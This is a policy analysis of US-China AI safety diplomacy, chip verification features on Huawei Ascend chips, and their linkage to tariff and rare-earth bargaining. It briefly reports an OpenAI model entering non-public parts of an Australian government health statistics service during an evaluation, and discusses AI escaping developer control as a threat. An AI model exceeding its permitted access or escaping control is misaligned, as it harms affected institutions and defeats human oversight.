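Some of China's most senior scientists have signed joint statements with Western researchers through the International Dialogues on AI Safety. They include Andrew Yao, who won the Turing Award, computing's highest honour, and Zhang Yaqin, who heads an AI institute at Tsinghua University. In Beijing in March 2024, the signatories proposed "red lines" for AI, including a ban on systems copying or improving themselves without explicit human approval. In Venice that September, they called for international research into ways to verify safety claims. None of these scientists has authority to negotiate, but Asia Society expects talks between governments to depend on people like them for technical expertise.

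American officials have focused on weapons and hacking. Government laboratories have tested Anthropic's models for nuclear risks in a classified setting since April 2024. Under an executive order from June 2026, developers can voluntarily give the government up to 30 days' access to a new model before release so that agencies can test its hacking ability.

Both governments also worry that AI could start or worsen a military crisis. They have made their most specific promises about this danger, perhaps because those promises don't slow either country's AI companies.

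### From Geneva to Shenzhen

The United States and China held their first official talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. The Americans described their approach to AI risk and raised concerns about Chinese misuse. By Beijing's account, its diplomats protested against American restrictions on China's AI industry, the most important of which are the chip controls. The two sides issued no joint statement, and the talks lapsed after the change of administration in Washington. Asia Society blames the fact that diplomats and White House officials ran the talks without the institutions that could test models.

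In Lima that November, Joe Biden and Xi affirmed that humans must keep control over any decision to use nuclear weapons. They offered no way to check this, and a feature on AI chips would not help, since software that recommends a launch could run on a few ordinary computers.

AI returned to the agenda when Donald Trump visited Beijing in May 2026. China announced a new AI dialogue afterwards but gave no time frame, and the United States issued no matching statement, according to CSIS's *What the Trump-Xi Summit Revealed, and Left Unsaid*. Trump said the two sides had talked about shared safety standards. His trade representative, Jamieson Greer, said they had not discussed chip export controls.

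The AI dialogue between China and the United States began in September, during trade consultations in the United States, according to China's commerce ministry (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*, 2026). Xi then visited the White House. *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026), the Chinese foreign ministry's list of results, includes the AI dialogue, with another exchange due in November, and a communication channel for AI incidents. The two militaries also agreed to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication as soon as possible. The list does not mention chips or verification.

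The White House calls the same forum the Super Intelligence Dialogue, but its fact sheet did not define an incident (Stan, 2026, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*). Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, wrote that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". Trump said he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

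Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who leads the American side, said on 10 November that he also expected the two sides to compare methods for testing advanced models before release. China's summary of the September agreement did not mention such a comparison. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) adds that neither government has said who will staff the incident channel, what they must report or what happens after an alert. As an example of what the channel might handle, the article describes a June 2026 incident in which an OpenAI model entered non-public parts of an Australian government health statistics service during an internal training and evaluation exercise. If a model did that to a Chinese ministry, Beijing might well take it for an American attack.

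Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, and the two governments described the result differently. Bessent said afterwards that the leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in major military decisions (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Trump said he and Xi had agreed to draw up AI safety rules together, according to the Russian news agency Sputnik. The account from China's state news agency, Xinhua, includes neither agreement. In it, Xi says the two countries should communicate more, guard against AI safety risks and keep AI under human control at all times. Neither side has explained how the military understanding would work (Udinmwen, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, 2026).

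Chips do not seem to have been part of the AI discussion in Shenzhen either. US officials said beforehand that Trump would not raise Nvidia (Stan, 2026, *Xi pitches AI cooperation before the Shenzhen summit with Trump*). Three days before the meeting, the Commerce Department again tightened China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese firms rent abroad.

### When joining would make sense

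Suppose the two countries considered an agreement to limit the most dangerous AI development, with features on both countries' chips to check it. Beijing would gain by joining if

(*p*₀ − *p*₁) × *H* > *C* + *G*

Here *p*₀ is the chance of an AI catastrophe that harms China if neither side holds back, *p*₁ is the chance if both do, and *H* is the harm. *C* is what China loses by adding the features, including secrecy, and *G* is what it loses by giving up its chance to catch up with the United States.

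All the numbers below are invented. They set *H* at 1,000 units and *C* at 5.

| Situation | Fall in risk (percentage points) | Harm avoided | Cost of features | Lost chance of catching up | Join? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 1.5 | 15 | 5 | 20 | No |
| An AI escapes its developer's control | 3 | 30 | 5 | 20 | Yes |
| An American model breaks into Chinese networks | 3 | 30 | 5 | 30 | No |
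| China has nearly closed the gap | 1.5 | 15 | 5 | 8 | Yes |
| China expects to overtake | 1.5 | 15 | 5 | 15 | No |

In the starting case, the agreement would have to cut the risk by more than 2.5 percentage points to be worth joining. That threshold depends heavily on *H*. Someone who thinks the catastrophe could be human extinction might set *H* at 10,000, in which case a cut of just over a quarter of a percentage point would be enough. Much of the disagreement about whether Beijing should want such a deal is about how bad and how likely the worst case is.

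A warning incident can make Beijing more or less interested in slowing AI development. If an AI escaped its developer's control, Chinese leaders would have more reason to want everyone to slow down. If an American model broke into Chinese networks, they would also fear AI more, but they would have a stronger reason to build an equally capable model.

Something like the latter has already happened on a small scale. In April 2026, Anthropic gave its Mythos model, which is unusually good at hacking, only to selected organisations. In DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*, Lizzi C. Lee of the Asia Society Policy Institute writes that Beijing at first dismissed the model as American hype, then began to worry that American firms could keep such models to themselves while Chinese infrastructure stayed exposed. She thinks this gave China a real incentive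 to support rules on misuse and crisis communication. But she expects Beijing to speed up its own work on AI agents, which it sees as a chance to leap ahead.

A freeze becomes easier for China to accept as the gap narrows, because it would lock in a smaller disadvantage. But if China expects to overtake the United States, a narrower gap makes a freeze less attractive, because China would be giving up its chance to lead. CSIS puts the American lead in models at months, while Bessent thinks Chinese chips are probably many years behind. Chinese officials might therefore accept a freeze if they judge the gap by models, but probably not if they judge it by chips.

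The type of limit also matters. The table assumes that both countries slow down in proportion, which preserves the American lead. Under a common ceiling on training, like the one Scher and colleagues proposed, *G* could be close to zero. Beijing would then have reason to join even in the starting case, and Washington would be the reluctant party.

The inequality also assumes that the United States will hold back. Suppose that one point of the 1.5-point fall in the starting case comes from American restraint and half a point from Chinese restraint. If Washington refused to hold back, the harm avoided would drop from 15 to 5, which would only just justify the features. Beijing could get that half a point by regulating its own companies, without foreign verification. Bessent said after Shenzhen that American laboratories had to keep their lead because it was the best defence against dangerous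 Chinese models. As long as that is American policy, Beijing has little reason to expect the restraint that would make its own features worthwhile.

### Genuine concern, or a way to get technology?

Some in Washington suspect that Beijing uses safety talks to gain access to American technology, and Beijing has given them reasons. Chinese diplomats complained in Geneva about restrictions, and Beijing objected in its 2023 governance initiative to unilateral measures that disrupt the AI supply chain. At the White House in September, Xi said the two countries should each use their strengths instead of guarding against each other, according to Xinhua. An American official could easily hear that as a request to lift export controls.

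Model testing raises a more specific suspicion. Asia Society reports that Chinese researchers say nobody can properly assess a system's safety without access to it, and that people in Washington can easily read this as pressure to share sensitive technology. The researchers have a point, because Chinese companies publish the weights of many of their best models, so American evaluators can download and test them, while Chinese evaluators cannot do the same with the leading American models.

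American companies also have good reason to be wary, because a rival can learn a lot from access to their models. CSIS notes that three American developers have reported distillation attacks, in which someone trains a new model on the answers of a better one. The two sides could reduce the problem by exchanging test methods and results instead of models. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, quoted by EconoTimes, suggests starting with limited, nonsensitive technical information.

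China's behaviour on chips does not fit well with the suspicion that the safety talks were mainly a way to get hardware. If they were, Chinese officials would probably have pressed for it in May, but according to Greer, export controls did not come up. Beijing has also held back purchases of the H200 chips that Washington is willing to sell, and Bessent said in November that there were few Chinese orders. Beijing did want foreign memory, but it reportedly asked for that in trade negotiations. The safety and trade talks are not completely separate, however, because the AI dialogue started inside the trade consultations and Bessent oversees both for the United States.

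Neither China nor the United States has built the institutions one would expect of a seriously alarmed government. Asia Society finds no Chinese body that both specialises in assessing the most advanced models and has authority across ministries. China's main AI safety association does not test models itself, although some of its members do. The United States has an agency that tests models, but it can't stop a release, and in April the White House pushed out its new director after four days.

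Beijing's worry about misuse is very probably sincere, because criminals with powerful AI would threaten China as well, and its regulators wrote their framework for Chinese companies. There is much less evidence that its leaders expect to lose control of AI soon. So far, Beijing has agreed only to measures that required it to give up almost nothing, so its record is weak evidence of how much it would give up. Offering it the joint trial on a rack of Ascend chips would be a better test, because it would get no memory, tools or models in return, only a better idea of whether the checks work.

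### Which dangers would chip features help with?

Chip features would do little to stop terrorists and criminals from misusing AI. They mostly need access to an existing model, which they can rent or download, and a location check doesn't detect what they ask it. Workload verification could confirm that a data centre runs only approved models, but the privacy protections Beijing would want also hide users' requests. Testing before release, safeguards in the models and ordinary policing would help much more, and each government already has its own reasons for them. Asia Society thinks nuclear, biological and chemical misuse may be the easiest subject for technical exchange, because neither country wants third parties to acquire such weapons. It considers cyberattacks harder to discuss, given China's record of hacking American infrastructure.

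Military accidents need a different remedy. The promise Bessent described is about whether a person makes the decision, which a chip cannot verify, least of all in military data centres that both countries would keep closed to inspectors. A quick way for officers to reach each other in a crisis would be more useful, which is presumably why the militaries are working on a memorandum. Christopher LaRoche, cited by EconoTimes, argues that the AI incident channel will also need shared criteria for when to send a warning and how to respond, or one side could still mistake a technical failure for an attack.

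Features on Chinese chips make the most sense as a safeguard against losing control of AI. No government wants its own AI to escape, so domestic rules could in principle deal with this danger, but a government that fears falling behind may let its companies take risks it would otherwise forbid. A promise to slow down helps only if the other side can tell whether it is being kept. A country would most likely break such a promise with a large training run, which workload verification could help detect. Location checks alone could not detect such a run, though they would make it harder to assemble a secret cluster from declared chips.

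Even here, the features must leave Beijing better off than less burdensome alternatives would. In the invented case where an AI escapes its developer's control, joining brings Beijing a net gain of 5. If a working incident channel and better domestic testing cut the risk by 0.6 points while Beijing gave up almost nothing, it would gain 6 without adding any features to its chips. Features would be the better choice only if they secured American restraint that talks could not.

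No such restraint is under discussion. Asia Society expects a process of at least one to two years that would start with narrow measures on cyber and biological misuse and reach loss of control only in its most optimistic scenario. Engineers would probably have to settle the Ascend 970's security hardware well before such a deal was ready. Beijing could still have Huawei build attestation into that chip for China's own use, such as checking that nobody has tampered with the chips in a state data centre. This would give foreigners no way to check anything, but if a serious accident later made a limit on training attractive, the hardware needed to verify it might already be in place.

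## Could chip governance be traded against rare earths and tariffs?

The United States and China have made few commitments in their AI talks, but they have exchanged concessions in their trade talks. Since 2025, they have bargained over tariffs, mineral exports, soybean purchases and access to Nvidia chips. Governance features could in principle be added to that bargaining through linkage, where a deal on one issue depends on a deal on another.

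### Why negotiators join issues

Two governments will make a deal on a single issue only if both gain from it. Linking two issues can help when each side cares more about a different one. The values below are invented.

| Issue | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Location checks on new Ascend chips | +4 | −5 |
| Lower tariffs on Chinese goods | −2 | +7 |
| Both together | +2 | +2 |

China would refuse the checks alone and Washington would refuse the tariff cut alone, but both would accept the two together. If Washington lost 7 instead of 2 from the tariff cut, linking the issues would not help.

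Linkage also gives each side a way to punish the other. If China switched off the location checks, no court could make it turn them back on, but Washington could restore the tariffs. But if Washington restored the tariffs because of a quarrel over steel or Taiwan, China would have no reason to keep reporting. Suppose the chip arrangement and the tariff deal each have an independent 80 percent chance of surviving their own disputes in any year. If a breakdown in either ends both, the checks have only a 64 percent chance of lasting the year.

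Washington might also hesitate to accuse China of breaking the chip agreement if that put soybean sales at risk.

### Beijing's rare-earth controls

Rare earths are 17 metals, several of which go into the strong magnets in electric motors and missiles. China refines more than 90 percent of the world's supply, according to Global Rift's *China's Rare-Earth Truce Now Expires January 10* (2026). In April 2025, in response to new American tariffs, Beijing began requiring a licence for every export of seven of these metals, including dysprosium and terbium, which help magnets keep their strength when hot. Ford shut a Chicago factory for a week that May because it could not get enough magnets.

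In October 2025 Beijing went much further, adding five more metals to its export controls and claiming authority over goods made abroad with Chinese rare earths, much as Washington does with goods made using American technology. According to *China's New Rare Earth and Magnet Restrictions Threaten U.S. Defense Supply Chains* (Baskaran, 2025), the rules covered products with even trace Chinese content and strengthened Beijing's position before a Trump-Xi meeting.

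Licensing suits bargaining because officials can slow or speed up shipments without announcing a new policy. The April rules have stayed in force throughout the truce, and in September 2026 the White House was still trying to restore shipments to what it called "appropriate levels", according to Fortune's *China and the U.S. agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). Supplies of some metals have improved. Smith's *China exports to US rise of rare earth critical to aerospace sector* (2026) reported that exports of yttrium, which aircraft engine makers need, rose in July.

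China supplies the rare earths, so Washington cannot offer them in exchange for governance features. Rare earths make those features harder to obtain, because Washington must use its concessions to maintain the supply of magnets made from them. If it also asked for checks on Huawei's chips, it would have to offer more or accept less of something else.

### A truce with many expiry dates

By April 2025, American tariffs on Chinese goods had reached 145 percent and Chinese tariffs on American goods 125 percent. Negotiators meeting in Geneva in May cut them to 30 and 10 percent for 90 days. Within weeks, Washington complained that Beijing was withholding rare-earth licences, and Beijing complained about new American technology restrictions, including the Commerce Department's warning that using Ascend chips could breach export rules. A meeting in London in June saved the truce, and talks in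 Stockholm and Madrid kept it going.

The trade truce nearly collapsed that autumn. At the end of September, the Commerce Department's affiliates rule extended its trade blacklists to companies at least half owned by blacklisted firms. Ten days later China announced the October controls, and Trump threatened a further 100 percent tariff. After talks in Kuala Lumpur, Trump and Xi met in Busan, South Korea, on 30 October, and each side suspended its newest measures for a year.

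The September 2026 summit in Washington added modest trade commitments. The two governments pledged to keep working on reciprocal tariff cuts covering about $30 billion of goods, mostly non-sensitive items such as farm products and holiday decorations. China agreed to import at least 10 million tonnes of American coal in 2027 and 2028. Bessent said China was keeping its promise to buy 25 million tonnes of soybeans but buying too little of other farm goods, according to *US, China extend trade truce to Jan 10* (2026). He also announced a two-month extension of the truce while the two sides explored "a bigger deal as opposed to just a series of smaller things".

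Neither side has abolished the measures it suspended, and several could return in January.

| Suspended measure | Imposed by | Suspension ends |
|---|---|---|
| Fees on ships linked to Chinese shipbuilding | United States | 9 January 2027 |
| Affiliates rule | United States | 10 January 2027 |
| October 2025 rare-earth controls | China | 10 January 2027 |
| Near-ban on sales of gallium, germanium and antimony to the US | China | 27 January 2027 |

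These dates come from Newsroom America's *USTR Pushes Three Section 301 Deadlines Into 2027* (2026), the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026), AsiaOne's *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026) and *China continues suspending part of control measures on dual-use items export* (2026).

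Beijing can keep a lot of control over exports even after it suspends a ban. China has paused its ban on exporting goods with military uses to 16 American entities, but Xinhua's *China extends suspension of export controls on 16 U.S. entities* (2026) reports that exporters must still apply for a licence to supply them.

The truce has not stopped retaliation either. On 8 June 2026, Washington added firms to its list of Chinese military companies. Two weeks later, Beijing restricted exports to ten American entities, including the rare-earth producer MP Materials, according to Shanghai Metals Market's *China Hits Back*. If Ascend chips had been sending location reports to an international body at the time, Beijing could have stopped the reports as part of its response.

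### The H20 and the H200

Washington has already used AI chips in bargaining over rare earths and tariffs. Nvidia designed the H20 to stay within American export limits. It has about 15 percent of the H100's processing power but reads memory slightly faster, which makes it useful for running existing models.

In April 2025, Washington told Nvidia that it needed a licence to sell the H20 to China, which amounted to a ban. Nvidia warned that it could lose up to $5.5 billion. In July the government reversed itself, and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said the reversal was part of the trade deal on magnets. In August, Nvidia and AMD agreed to give the US government 15 percent of their revenue from the Chinese sales. By then Chinese regulators were questioning Nvidia about back doors and discouraging purchases. Nvidia sold only about $50 million worth of H20s in the quarter that ended in October.

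Trump then offered a much better chip. In December 2025, he said that Nvidia could sell approved Chinese customers the H200, which has as much processing power as the H100 and faster memory. The January rule required exporters to show that sales would not reduce the chip supply available to American customers. Nextgov's *Lawmakers worry over new rule that will allow sales of Nvidia’s H200* (2026) reported that buyers had to screen their own customers and that an independent US laboratory had to test the chips. The government also replaced the revenue share with a 25 percent tariff, charged when the Taiwanese-made chips entered the United States on their way to China.

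In late February, a Commerce Department official told Congress that Nvidia had sold no H200s to China, according to Bloomberg Government's *Nvidia Has Sold Zero H200s to China, Top US Export Enforcer Says* (2026). By May, Washington had approved about ten buyers, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance. Each could buy up to 75,000 chips, according to Stan (2026), in *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two*, but Chinese customs was still blocking the chips in September.

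Beijing did let in a few H200 chips. James (2026), in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*, reported that the first deliveries arrived in August and that buyers had to keep most of their allowance outside the mainland. People cited in AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026) said that by November several internet companies had about 10,000 chips each, while roughly 600,000 were in Hong Kong awaiting Beijing's permission.

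On 17 November, Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said the company had sold $2.4 billion worth of licensed chips to China in the previous quarter but had stopped shipping them. She gave no reason, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). If an H200 costs about $25,000, sales of $2.4 billion amount to fewer than 100,000 chips, so either Nvidia had not yet booked most of the Hong Kong stock as sales or the reported size of that stock is too high.

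### What Beijing's reluctance says about its priorities

China's technology companies want Nvidia's chips. An eight-chip H200 server cost more than 6 million yuan in mainland China by the end of October, about three times as much as a year earlier. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent have also ordered more than 3 million units of a weaker Nvidia graphics card that export rules allow, for more than $35 billion.

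The Information reported in July that Chinese officials might let companies buy limited numbers of H200s for training models but wanted them to run models on Chinese processors. That keeps orders going to Huawei. Letting firms use Nvidia chips abroad gives China some of the chips' computing power without taking customers from Huawei at home.

The H200s waiting in Hong Kong would provide about 600,000 H100-equivalents, or two-thirds of what Epoch AI expects Huawei to make this year. Each contains six stacks of HBM, or 3.6 million in total. Sold separately, those stacks would be enough for 900,000 Ascend 950DTs, which would provide about 455,000 H100-equivalents before any packaging losses. The finished chips would give China more processing power, but Beijing has held them back, and it reportedly asked Washington in 2025 to let it buy memory.

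This suggests that China's leaders value the means to make their own chips far more than finished American chips. The evidence isn't conclusive, because the memory request came before Trump offered the H200, and Beijing may also be holding out for Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips. Beijing had also just watched Washington ban, allow and tax the H20 within four months, which would make any buyer cautious. Even so, offering more H200s in return for governance features would probably get Washington very little.

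### How a feature might enter a trade package

Washington has already attached technical conditions to a chip deal, requiring testing and customer screening for the H200. But the H200 is an American product, and Beijing could decline to buy it. Governance features on Ascend chips would need China's active cooperation.

Tariff cuts of the size now under discussion might cover the cost of the governance hardware but leave nothing to compensate Beijing for the lost secrecy. If Washington cut tariffs by ten percentage points on $30 billion of Chinese goods, the saving would be $3 billion a year, which Chinese exporters would share with American importers. China would also have to cut its own tariffs in return. If Huawei made 1.5 million chips a year at $20,000 each, Aarne and Petrie's illustrative overhead of 5 to 10 percent would cost between $1.5 billion and $3 billion a year.

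Permanently withdrawing the affiliates rule would probably be worth more to China, because the rule threatens the supplies of many companies at once. But Beijing could say that it already suspended its own October controls in exchange for the rule's suspension, so Washington would have to offer more than another extension.

An illustrative package could have three steps:

1. In January, the two governments renew the truce for a year. They also agree to try location checks for six months at one commercial data centre in each country.
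2. If the trial works, China gives an international body the serial numbers of new Ascend chips at a list of commercial sites. Washington withdraws the affiliates rule except for subsidiaries of military companies.
3. In late 2028, Huawei puts location checks on the Ascend 970. Washington cuts tariffs on a further list of goods and keeps them low for as long as the reports arrive.

Many in Congress would object to the second step because it gives up a security measure. In January 2026, the House Foreign Affairs Committee voted 42 to 2 for a bill to restrict chip exports to China despite White House opposition, according to Roll Call (2026). Matt Pottinger, a former deputy national security adviser, told the committee that selling H200s would "supercharge" China's military modernisation, according to The Star's *Trump administration faces backlash over Nvidia H200 AI chip sales to China* (2026).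 Democrats had already demanded an explanation for the H200 decision, and they won control of Congress in November. Since these critics were attacking chip sales, some might accept tariff cuts in return for checks on Huawei, but they would still doubt that an administration invested in a trade deal would enforce it strictly.

That doubt is reasonable. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Commerce Department's export control bureau, pressed staff to approve H200 sales faster, according to three people cited in The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China*. He also signed the extension of the affiliates suspension. If his bureau had to judge China's compliance, it might face similar pressure to overlook a missing report.

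In Beijing, the main conflict would probably be between ministries. The Commerce Ministry runs the trade talks and would get credit for lower tariffs. The industry ministry and economic planners want to protect Huawei, and the cyberspace regulator and security services would worry about foreign access. These last four would be accepting harm to the chip industry so that exporters of goods such as holiday decorations could sell more to Americans.

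Trade officials on both sides also have easier things to agree on. In *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026), George Chen of The Asia Group, a consultancy, said farm trade was relatively simple to advance compared with AI and chip controls. The Board of Trade that the two governments set up this year held its first meeting on 13 November, and its agricultural group will meet next. Chip verification would probably have to enter the trade talks through Bessent, because he also handles the AI talks.

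### Could a short truce support a long commitment?

If the two sides kept renewing the truce for two months at a time, they would need 12 renewals after 10 January to reach early 2029, just after Huawei plans to release the Ascend 970. If each renewal had a 90 percent chance of success, the truce would have a 28 percent chance of lasting that long. At 95 percent, its chances would be slightly better than even. If the renewals were yearly, with a 90 percent chance of success each time, the truce would have an 81 percent chance of lasting until then.

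The truce has been more durable than its short terms suggest. The two governments have extended it every time it approached expiry, and they repaired the breakdown of October 2025 within a month by each reversing the measures that had caused it. Governance features are poorly suited to that kind of bargaining. If China suspended location reports for three months during a tariff dispute and then resumed them, inspectors would have to find and recheck every chip that might have moved.

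If the truce lapsed, any security hardware already built into Huawei's chips would remain. The bigger problem is that Beijing has little reason to order changes to the Ascend 970 in return for a concession that might expire before Huawei finishes the design.

Washington and Beijing could use trade concessions to start a chip agreement, but it would help to separate that agreement from the trade deal after the first exchange. The chip agreement could have its own term of several years and its own dispute process. Each government would promise to keep it out of other disputes and to respond to a breach only by withdrawing one named concession. Either could still break that promise, but doing so would be a more serious step than letting a two-month extension lapse.

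The "bigger deal" that Bessent wants might provide those longer terms, but he has not promised one by January. Both governments also benefit from short deadlines, because each expiry gives them another chance to ask for something. While terms stay short, trade concessions could plausibly secure a six-month trial at two data centres, but they are a poor basis for a feature that Huawei would have to design soon and keep working for years.

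## Would foreign customers push Huawei to build verifiable chips?

Foreign customers could give Huawei a commercial reason to build attestation into its chips, and that reason would remain after a trade truce ended. A ministry or bank outside China might refuse to put sensitive data on a chip whose software it cannot check. But Huawei has barely begun to export Ascend chips, and customers need to know different things about a chip than foreign governments do.

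### Huawei's attempts to sell Ascend abroad

In May 2025, Malaysia's deputy communications minister, Teo Nie Ching, announced a national AI system built on Ascend chips. It would start with eight chips, according to Developing Telecoms' *Malaysia’s MITI says govt not involved in AI project*. Teo's prepared speech included a promise of 3,000 by 2026, according to Bloomberg Law's *Malaysia Downplays Huawei Deal as US Checks China’s AI Reach* (2025). The ministry withdrew the remarks a day later. The US Commerce Department had just issued its warning about using Ascend chips, though it soon softened the wording. Huawei said it had sold no Ascend chips in Malaysia, according to Lim's *The U.S. is targeting Huawei’s AI chips* (2025).

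That July, Huawei offered older Ascend 910B chips, in the low thousands, to buyers in the United Arab Emirates, Saudi Arabia and Thailand. The Jerusalem Post reported that nobody had signed a deal and the Emiratis had shown no interest. Bloomberg Law's *Huawei Seeks AI Chip Clients in Middle East, Southeast Asia* (2025) reported that the two Gulf states had recently agreed to buy well over a million Nvidia and AMD chips. Huawei also offered foreign customers remote use of a China-based CloudMatrix 384, a system of 384 linked Ascend chips (TrendForce's *Huawei Reportedly Looks to Sell Ascend 910B* (2025)).

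Huawei made Egypt a better offer in August 2026. According to *Huawei bid to build Egypt's AI data centres, US counters* (Stan, 2026), it proposed 1,408 Ascend 950-series chips for training and another 600, either 950-series or 910B, for running models, and promised to finish in 12 months. The State Department responded by trying to assemble a rival bid from Nvidia, AMD and Microsoft. A sale would have been the first confirmed export of Ascend chips, but neither Huawei nor Egypt appears to have announced one since.

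In September, Malaysia's government was again considering Huawei chips. It was leaning towards the Ascend 910C for a $494 million project but had signed nothing, according to a Bloomberg report relayed in *Malaysia weighs Huawei AI chips despite a US warning* (Stan, 2026). Huawei also planned to launch the Ascend 950 in South Korea at the end of 2026 through two local distributors (Tom's Hardware, *China’s Huawei to enter South Korean AI chip market*). In June, the head of Huawei's Latin American cloud business said it was studying whether to use Ascend chips there but gave no timeline (Patrick, 2026, *Huawei considering deploying Ascend AI chips in Latin America, cloud chief says*).

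Huawei has no confirmed foreign sales of its Ascend AI chips, so it probably exports almost none of them. The table compares the proposals with the 1.5 million Ascends that Epoch AI expects Huawei to make in 2026. The Malaysian figure is an upper limit because it assumes the whole budget is spent on chips at $20,000 each. The Korean figure assumes one sale of the largest system Huawei plans to offer there.

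| Possible sale | Chips | Share of 2026 output |
|---|---|---|
| Egypt | 2,008 | 0.1% |
| South Korea, one full system | 8,192 | 0.5% |
| Malaysia, whole budget | 24,700 | 1.6% |
| All three | 34,900 | 2.3% |

### Why a customer might want attestation

Suppose a Malaysian hospital rents Ascend chips from a local cloud company to analyse patient records. Before sending any records, the hospital's computer sends the chip a random number and requests a signed report of the software it is running. The report must include the number, so that nobody can reuse an old report. If the software is an approved version, the hospital sends its encrypted records and the key to decrypt them.

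This check would show that the chip is genuine, not a relabelled older model, and that nobody has altered its software. The chip also has to isolate its memory from the rest of the server so that the cloud company can't read the records. Engineers call the combination confidential computing.

Malaysia has a clear use for confidential computing. State-linked Telekom Malaysia would run the national AI project, which is meant to keep sensitive government information inside the country, according to Telecompaper's *Malaysia considers using Huawei chips for USD 494 million national AI project*. Confidential computing could let each ministry use the system without having to trust the operator's staff or the other ministries that share it.

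Nvidia has offered the feature since the H100, and Microsoft's cloud rents out H100s that use it. Apple goes further with its own servers. An iPhone sends a request to them only if their software matches a version that Apple has published for outside researchers to inspect. Huawei's cloud business sells isolated computing areas with attestation, though these run on ordinary processors. In 2024, researchers at Huawei's Zurich laboratory published Ascend-CC, a design for confidential computing on Ascend chips, and reported little loss of speed when they ran Meta's Llama models on it. It is unclear how much of that design Huawei used in the Ascend 950.

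Huawei therefore has the expertise to build attestation for customers. Persuading them to trust the signatures would be harder, because Huawei issues the keys. A Malaysian ministry may trust Huawei to protect its data from the local cloud company but not from the Chinese government. The remote service in China would increase that doubt, since the hardware would also be under Chinese jurisdiction.

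### Customers and governments need different proof

The Internet Engineering Task Force, which writes technical standards for the internet, published a general design for attestation in 2023. A device sends evidence to a verifier, which checks it and passes the result to whoever relies on it. That could be a bank or an inspectorate. The hardware would be nearly the same for both, but they would need different evidence.

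| | Customer | Foreign government |
|---|---|---|
| Likely cheat | Cloud company's staff or a hacker | The chip's owner, perhaps with help from Huawei and the Chinese state |
| Chips that must report | Those the customer is using | Every declared chip |
| Facts needed | Genuine chip, unaltered software | Also location, or the amount and type of work |
| Who decides whether to share the report | Customer | Terms of an agreement |

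Commercial systems are weakest against physical tampering by whoever holds the hardware, which is the kind of cheating governments worry about most. In October 2025, American researchers showed that someone with physical access to a server could steal its signing keys with less than $1,000 of equipment. They took keys from Intel and AMD processors and used them to undermine Nvidia's confidential computing too. A bank may accept that risk because a cloud company caught opening its servers would lose its customers. An inspector could not accept it, because a government hiding a training run would control the building and could give its engineers months to work on the hardware.

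Confidential computing can also make a government's inspections harder, because a cloud company that cannot see what its customers are running cannot tell an inspector whether one of them is training a large model. The chip could attest to the customer's program as well, so that the inspector could check it against an approved list, but the customer would have to agree to that.

Huawei would do some of the engineering that governance features require by meeting customers' demands. But a report that goes only to a hospital would not make Beijing more willing to show foreign officials where its chips are.

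### Could buyers turn a preference into a requirement?

Large buyers can require security hardware in their contracts. In 2014, the Pentagon began requiring new computers to contain a Trusted Platform Module (TPM) wherever its security guides called for one. A TPM is a small chip that stores cryptographic keys and can sign a statement about the computer's software. In 2021, Microsoft made a recent version of the TPM compulsory for Windows 11, which put pressure on almost every PC maker, including China's Lenovo.

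No buyer appears to have asked Huawei for anything similar on an Ascend chip in a public tender. The published details of the Egyptian bid cover the number of chips, their uses and the schedule, but not attestation. The closest binding rule may be the European Union's Cyber Resilience Act. From December 2027, companies selling digital products in the EU will have to protect the software against tampering and provide security updates. The Act could cover Ascend chips sold in the EU, but it would not require them to report their location or activity to any government.

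Insurers could add pressure. After heavy losses to ransomware, many began asking companies to protect logins with a second check, such as a code sent to a phone, before selling them cyber insurance. An insurer could charge a data centre less if its chips could prove what software they were running. No insurer appears to do this for AI chips, and the American warning about Ascend would probably worry insurers more than what software the chips were running.

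The strongest requirement on Huawei might come from data centres that also want American chips. In November 2025, Washington approved exports to Emirati and Saudi companies on condition that they met security and reporting requirements. Soliman (2026), in *US Authorizes Chips for the UAE, Saudi Arabia*, argues that writing such standards into rules encourages emerging markets to choose American technology over Chinese alternatives. But this means a data centre that agreed to them would be more likely to exclude Huawei than to ask it for better proof.

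Washington could instead let a data centre in Malaysia, for example, keep its Nvidia licence only if every accelerator in the building reported its location, including any Huawei Ascends. Malaysia could then buy from both the United States and China, and Huawei would have to build the feature to make the sale. But the United States would first have to accept the use of Ascend chips abroad, which it has spent more than a year discouraging.

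### Buyers who would rather not be checked

Some customers will want a Chinese chip because it does not send reports to anyone. Huawei can offer foreign cloud companies an alternative to Nvidia's compulsory tracking software. Balian Wang, president of Huawei Korea, promised Korean companies "a second option beyond Nvidia", according to Financial News. That pitch would be less appealing if Huawei's chips were open to outside inspection.

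Egypt might be a customer that would not push for verifiable chips. Huawei and iFlytek, a Chinese company on an American blacklist, proposed computing there for military, surveillance and other government uses, according to *America's sanctions are now China's Huawei sales pitch* (2026), a Washington Examiner opinion article by Kristian Stout of the International Center for Law & Economics. Stout argues that slow American licensing pushes buyers towards Huawei. A military that chose Huawei's Ascend chips to escape American conditions would hardly ask for reports to an international body.

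The American warning gives even civilian buyers a reason to avoid chips that report their location, because a signed statement that an Ascend chip is operating in Kuala Lumpur would be strong evidence for an American official preparing a penalty. Lim reported that China's commerce ministry has also threatened legal action against anyone who helps carry out the American measures, so a distributor that passed such statements on could be in legal trouble in both countries.

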